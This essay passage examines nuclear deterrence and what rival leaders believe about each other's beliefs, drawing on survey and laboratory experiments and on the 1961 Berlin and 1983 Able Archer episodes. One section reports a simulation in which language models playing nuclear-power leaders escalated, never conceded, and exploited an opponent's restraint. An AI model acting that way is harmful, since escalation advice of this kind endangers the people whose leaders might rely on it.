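Supporters of accepting vulnerability point out that no shield will be reliable enough to protect the whole country. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome* argues that even a partial shield upsets the balance and encourages rivals to build more weapons. In 2018 Putin announced new nuclear weapons that he said would defeat American defences. If Russia can retaliate anyway, the United States gives up little by admitting it, and doing so gives Russian leaders one less reason to suspect that Washington hopes to win a nuclear war.

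Acceptance seems the better policy toward Russia, at least, but Russia would have little reason to trust a declaration alone. Colby proposed narrower agreements in which each side demonstrates that a particular system cannot prevent the other from retaliating. That could work for interceptors in orbit, which other countries can count. It would be much harder for submarine tracking, because showing Russian officers the limits of American sonar would also reveal what it can detect.

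## Do decision-makers reason about what the other side believes?

Proposals to reassure Russia about its submarines assume that Russian leaders think about what Washington knows, and that American leaders care what Moscow thinks. The evidence on whether people reason this way comes from surveys, laboratory games played for small sums, and partly opened archives from a few crises. Most people in the experiments seem to manage between one and three layers of this reasoning. Governments have sometimes got the second layer badly wrong.

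### Reputation as a belief about beliefs

Leaders often say they must stand firm in one crisis so that rivals will expect them to stand firm in the next. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that most research on such reputations neglects what each side believes about the other's beliefs. In their example from the game of chicken, a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window so that she can no longer swerve, which should make her opponent swerve. But if he wrongly believes that she has a spare under the seat, and she doesn't know that he believes this, she has given up her ability to swerve without making him any more likely to swerve.

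The missing half arises because each side's resolve, its willingness to hold out, depends on the other's. Suppose country A stood firm in the last crisis. B now thinks A is tougher, which is the first-order effect. This makes B more willing to give way, A sees this and becomes more willing to hold out, B expects that too, and so on. These later steps are the higher-order effect.

Dafoe and colleagues developed a framework for estimating how much of a reputation's effect is direct and how much comes through beliefs about beliefs. They applied it in a survey experiment on "quasi-elites", people who stand in for real decision-makers. Beliefs about beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the total effect. At those shares, a record of firmness that directly raised a country's perceived resolve by 10 points would raise it by 17 to 33 points in total.

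A simple formula shows how the steps could add up to so much. If the direct effect is $d$, and each side's resolve falls by a fraction $k$ of any rise in the other's, the total is

$$d(1+k^2+k^4+\cdots)=\frac{d}{1-k^2},$$

and the higher-order share is $k^2$. A share of 40 per cent needs a $k$ of about 0.63, and 70 per cent needs about 0.84. Fear spread among Baliga and Sjöström's leaders through a similar multiplier, but there both sides became more aggressive, while here one side's confidence grows as the other's shrinks.

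The survey respondents had nothing at stake. The result is good evidence that informed people can follow this reasoning when a question leads them to it, but weaker evidence that a president would do so unprompted during a crisis.

### Coffee before nine

In theory, players of the electronic mail game who lack common knowledge will never take a risk together, however many messages they exchange. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) applied the same structure to a story about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. Both want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both are heavily penalized.

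Someone who arrives at 8:50 does not know whether her colleague is in time for coffee. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both are in time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know this. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that the colleague knows. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both are in time. The only plan that avoids any risk of a mismatch is for both always to go to the office, which would have let each player keep \$9.80 of a \$10 bonus.

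Hardly anyone played that way. The 802 participants were 680 online workers and 122 Danish students. When they arrived at 8:50, they chose the canteen about half the time. They chose it about nine times in ten when they arrived at 8:40, and almost always when they arrived earlier. The online workers kept an average of \$2.36, and only 46 of their 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. Repeated penalties barely changed their choices.

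Afterwards Bolander and colleagues asked participants what time the pair could have agreed on in advance as safe for going to the canteen. About three-quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time. Bolander and colleagues infer that people take the other's point of view once or twice, possibly three times, and then treat what they have concluded as common knowledge.

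The players' choices were more reasonable than these figures suggest. If a player arrived at 8:40, the colleague was equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague who arrived at 8:30 would almost certainly choose the canteen, while one who arrived at 8:50 would be undecided, so the canteen was the matching choice about three times in four. Going to the office made sense only for someone who expected the colleague to follow the argument to its end, and almost nobody did. Lederman similarly objects that the theory requires players to be too confident in each other's logic.

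The theorists Binmore and Samuelson predicted that players in the mail game would heed messages if they could choose whether to send them, or had to pay to do so. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several versions of the game and found little support for this prediction, and in some cases the opposite.

People are much better at recognising a public event than at counting layers of belief, as the cartoons of the library guards suggested. De Freitas and colleagues found the same when they gave written stories to 60 other adults. The adults' confidence in beliefs about a public event barely fell, from 76 points out of 100 at two layers to 73 at six. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, had already linked this ability to the choices people make. Its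 four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants were more willing to risk a joint venture after a public signal than after a series of private messages.

A government that wants a rival to know something, and to know that it is known, would probably do better with a visible act than with several rounds of private assurances. Unlike the coffee drinkers, leaders have advisers who can write down the layers of what each side knows about the other's knowledge, but this helps only if someone thinks to ask them.

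### Does common knowledge matter as much as the theory says?

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, peace depends on whether the two sides read the situation slightly differently. The model uses the theory of *global games*, which also predicts when traders will attack a currency, and economists have tested it in that setting.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona for 25 sessions of 15 players. Each player chose between a sure payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option that paid a varying amount $Y$ if enough others chose it too, and nothing otherwise. In most sessions, when $Y$ was 50, the risky option paid only if at least eight of the fifteen players chose it. Everyone saw $Y$ in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player saw only a private hint within 10 points of $Y$.

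Players soon settled on stable cutoffs whether $Y$ was visible to all or they had only private hints, and the cutoffs varied no more from session to session when $Y$ was public. In theory, when the sure payment is 20 and $Y$ is public, the group can settle on any cutoff between 20 and 76, so the result should be hard to predict, whereas private hints allow only one cutoff. Public information made players somewhat more willing to take the risk, and they earned more. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), reports "only small differences in behavior".

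This is evidence against the sudden break that the theory predicts when common knowledge becomes slightly imperfect. But shared facts do not seem to remove doubt about what others will do. Players who could all see $Y$ still acted as though each of the others would join in with some fixed probability. When the payoffs changed, their cutoffs moved in the direction that the theory of private information predicts, though its exact numbers were wrong. For nuclear powers, this suggests that what each side stands to lose from being struck first matters whether or not the sides have exactly the same information.

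Group size also matters. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of players reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practising in easier ones. That is mildly encouraging for a rivalry between two states.

### Rockets for a dollar

Only one of these experiments is about mutual destruction. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired 228 students at an Australian university for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned a few dollars and could buy a "rocket" for one dollar. For \$1.50, a player could also strike. A player with more rockets than the other wiped out the victim's past earnings and 90 per cent of the victim's future ones. A strike between equals ruined both, and a strike by the weaker player ruined only the striker. (The instructions called rockets "tokens"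 and striking "deactivating".)

Nobody could make money by striking. Players who cared only about money, and knew this of each other, would never have bought a rocket.

| Condition | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
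| Same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's arsenals, nobody struck while the arsenals were equal. One player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those players struck, nine of them at the first opportunity. When arsenals were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal at some point and none of them fought. The three strikes in that condition all ruined both players, and one was a mistake.

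Secrecy therefore kept the peace better than openness, which counts against the view that deterrence needs common knowledge of forces. Players who could see the rival's arsenal knew when it was weak as well as when it was strong, while those who could not see it had to allow for being ruined. Governments that keep their plans vague rely on the same doubt. But the rockets resemble vulnerable forces, because a lead of half a rocket was enough to disarm the other side completely. A side with submarines that would survive an attack has no such weakness to hide.

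The pairs with an uneven start also support Chassang and Padró i Miquel's prediction that a very large gap can be safer than a small one. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets.

Abbink and colleagues think fear drove much of this, but they did not ask players in each round what they expected the other to do, or what they thought the other expected of them. A player who struck might have feared an attack, or worried that the other player was afraid enough to attack. The player might also have wanted to stop paying for rockets, or enjoyed striking.

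### Khrushchev's missing missiles

Leaders have sometimes acted on beliefs about what the other side believed. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile strength, and when Americans worried publicly about a "missile gap", he concluded that they believed him. In Dafoe and colleagues' account, he raised tensions over Berlin on that assumption, then had to back down when he learned that American policymakers did not believe his claims. Washington made sure he found out by leaking intelligence to NATO units that it knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

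The 1961 case fits Chadefaux's model much better than Iraq does. The Soviet Union, the weaker side, was bluffing, and for a time it did not know that the United States had found out. In September 1961 American intelligence, drawing on satellite photographs, cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. In the model, the stronger side can't convince the bluffer merely by saying that it knows. The leak avoided this problem because Soviet leaders could trust a secret that their own agents had stolen. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, then said publicly that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

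Khrushchev had other reasons to retreat. The Berlin Wall had already stopped East Germans from fleeing to the West. He dropped his deadline for a German settlement on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have caused that decision, though the leaks might have contributed.

### Able Archer

In 1983 the mistake may have been on the American side. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. They used a new message format and periods of radio silence. Petrov had dismissed his false alarm six weeks earlier, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was still looking for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights on late in Western ministries.

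Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the Western alert in response. Neither he nor his government knew how seriously Moscow was taking the possibility of an attack. Much of what Western leaders later learned came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

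An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and explained much of the alarm from Moscow as propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the evidence and disagreed. It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also judged that the officers who left the alert level unchanged had made the right decision, but had relied on instinct because nobody had told them about the Soviet fears. The review stayed secret until 2015.

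Some historians, among them Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles, think that later accounts exaggerate the danger. Files from the Soviet Union's allies suggest that their intelligence services followed the exercise and recognised that it was only an exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. Gordievsky saw the KGB's instructions but did not attend the leaders' discussions. The instructions may not show what the leaders believed, since an intelligence service may order its officers to look for something without expecting them to find it.

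The two accounts can be reconciled, since Soviet officers could have known that Able Archer was an exercise and still loaded some aircraft in case it was cover for an attack. On either account, American knowledge of Soviet beliefs was poor. Two official assessments, six years apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether Moscow had been afraid.

President Reagan did reason about what the Soviets believed. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. In 1984, after reading more intelligence, he still found it hard to believe that they feared an attack, and he asked his national security adviser whether they really could.

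### Simulated leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model had to assess its opponent in writing and forecast the opponent's next move before choosing what to announce and what to do. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model ever chose to concede. In two games, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cited the past restraint of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 just before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. The simulation's random accidents made both attacks worse. The models had no population to lose, and newer ones have since replaced them. The results are evidence about the models, and would be relevant to governments only if leaders took advice from such programs.

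### Crises that all ended the same way

Nuclear powers have never used nuclear weapons against each other, so researchers have no case of failure to compare with the successes. Suppose there have been twenty crises serious enough to count. If each had carried a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would have been a 54 per cent chance that all twenty passed without one. At 10 per cent each, the chance would have been 12 per cent, which is low but still plausible, so the historical record is consistent with either risk.

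The historical record can't show which beliefs kept the peace. According to the payoff tables, leaders with secure forces will wait however badly they misread each other. Khrushchev's mistake and the confusion of 1983 therefore fit two explanations equally well. Leaders' beliefs about what the other side believed may have hardly mattered, or they may have nearly caused a disaster. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities, but their participants have only a few dollars at stake.
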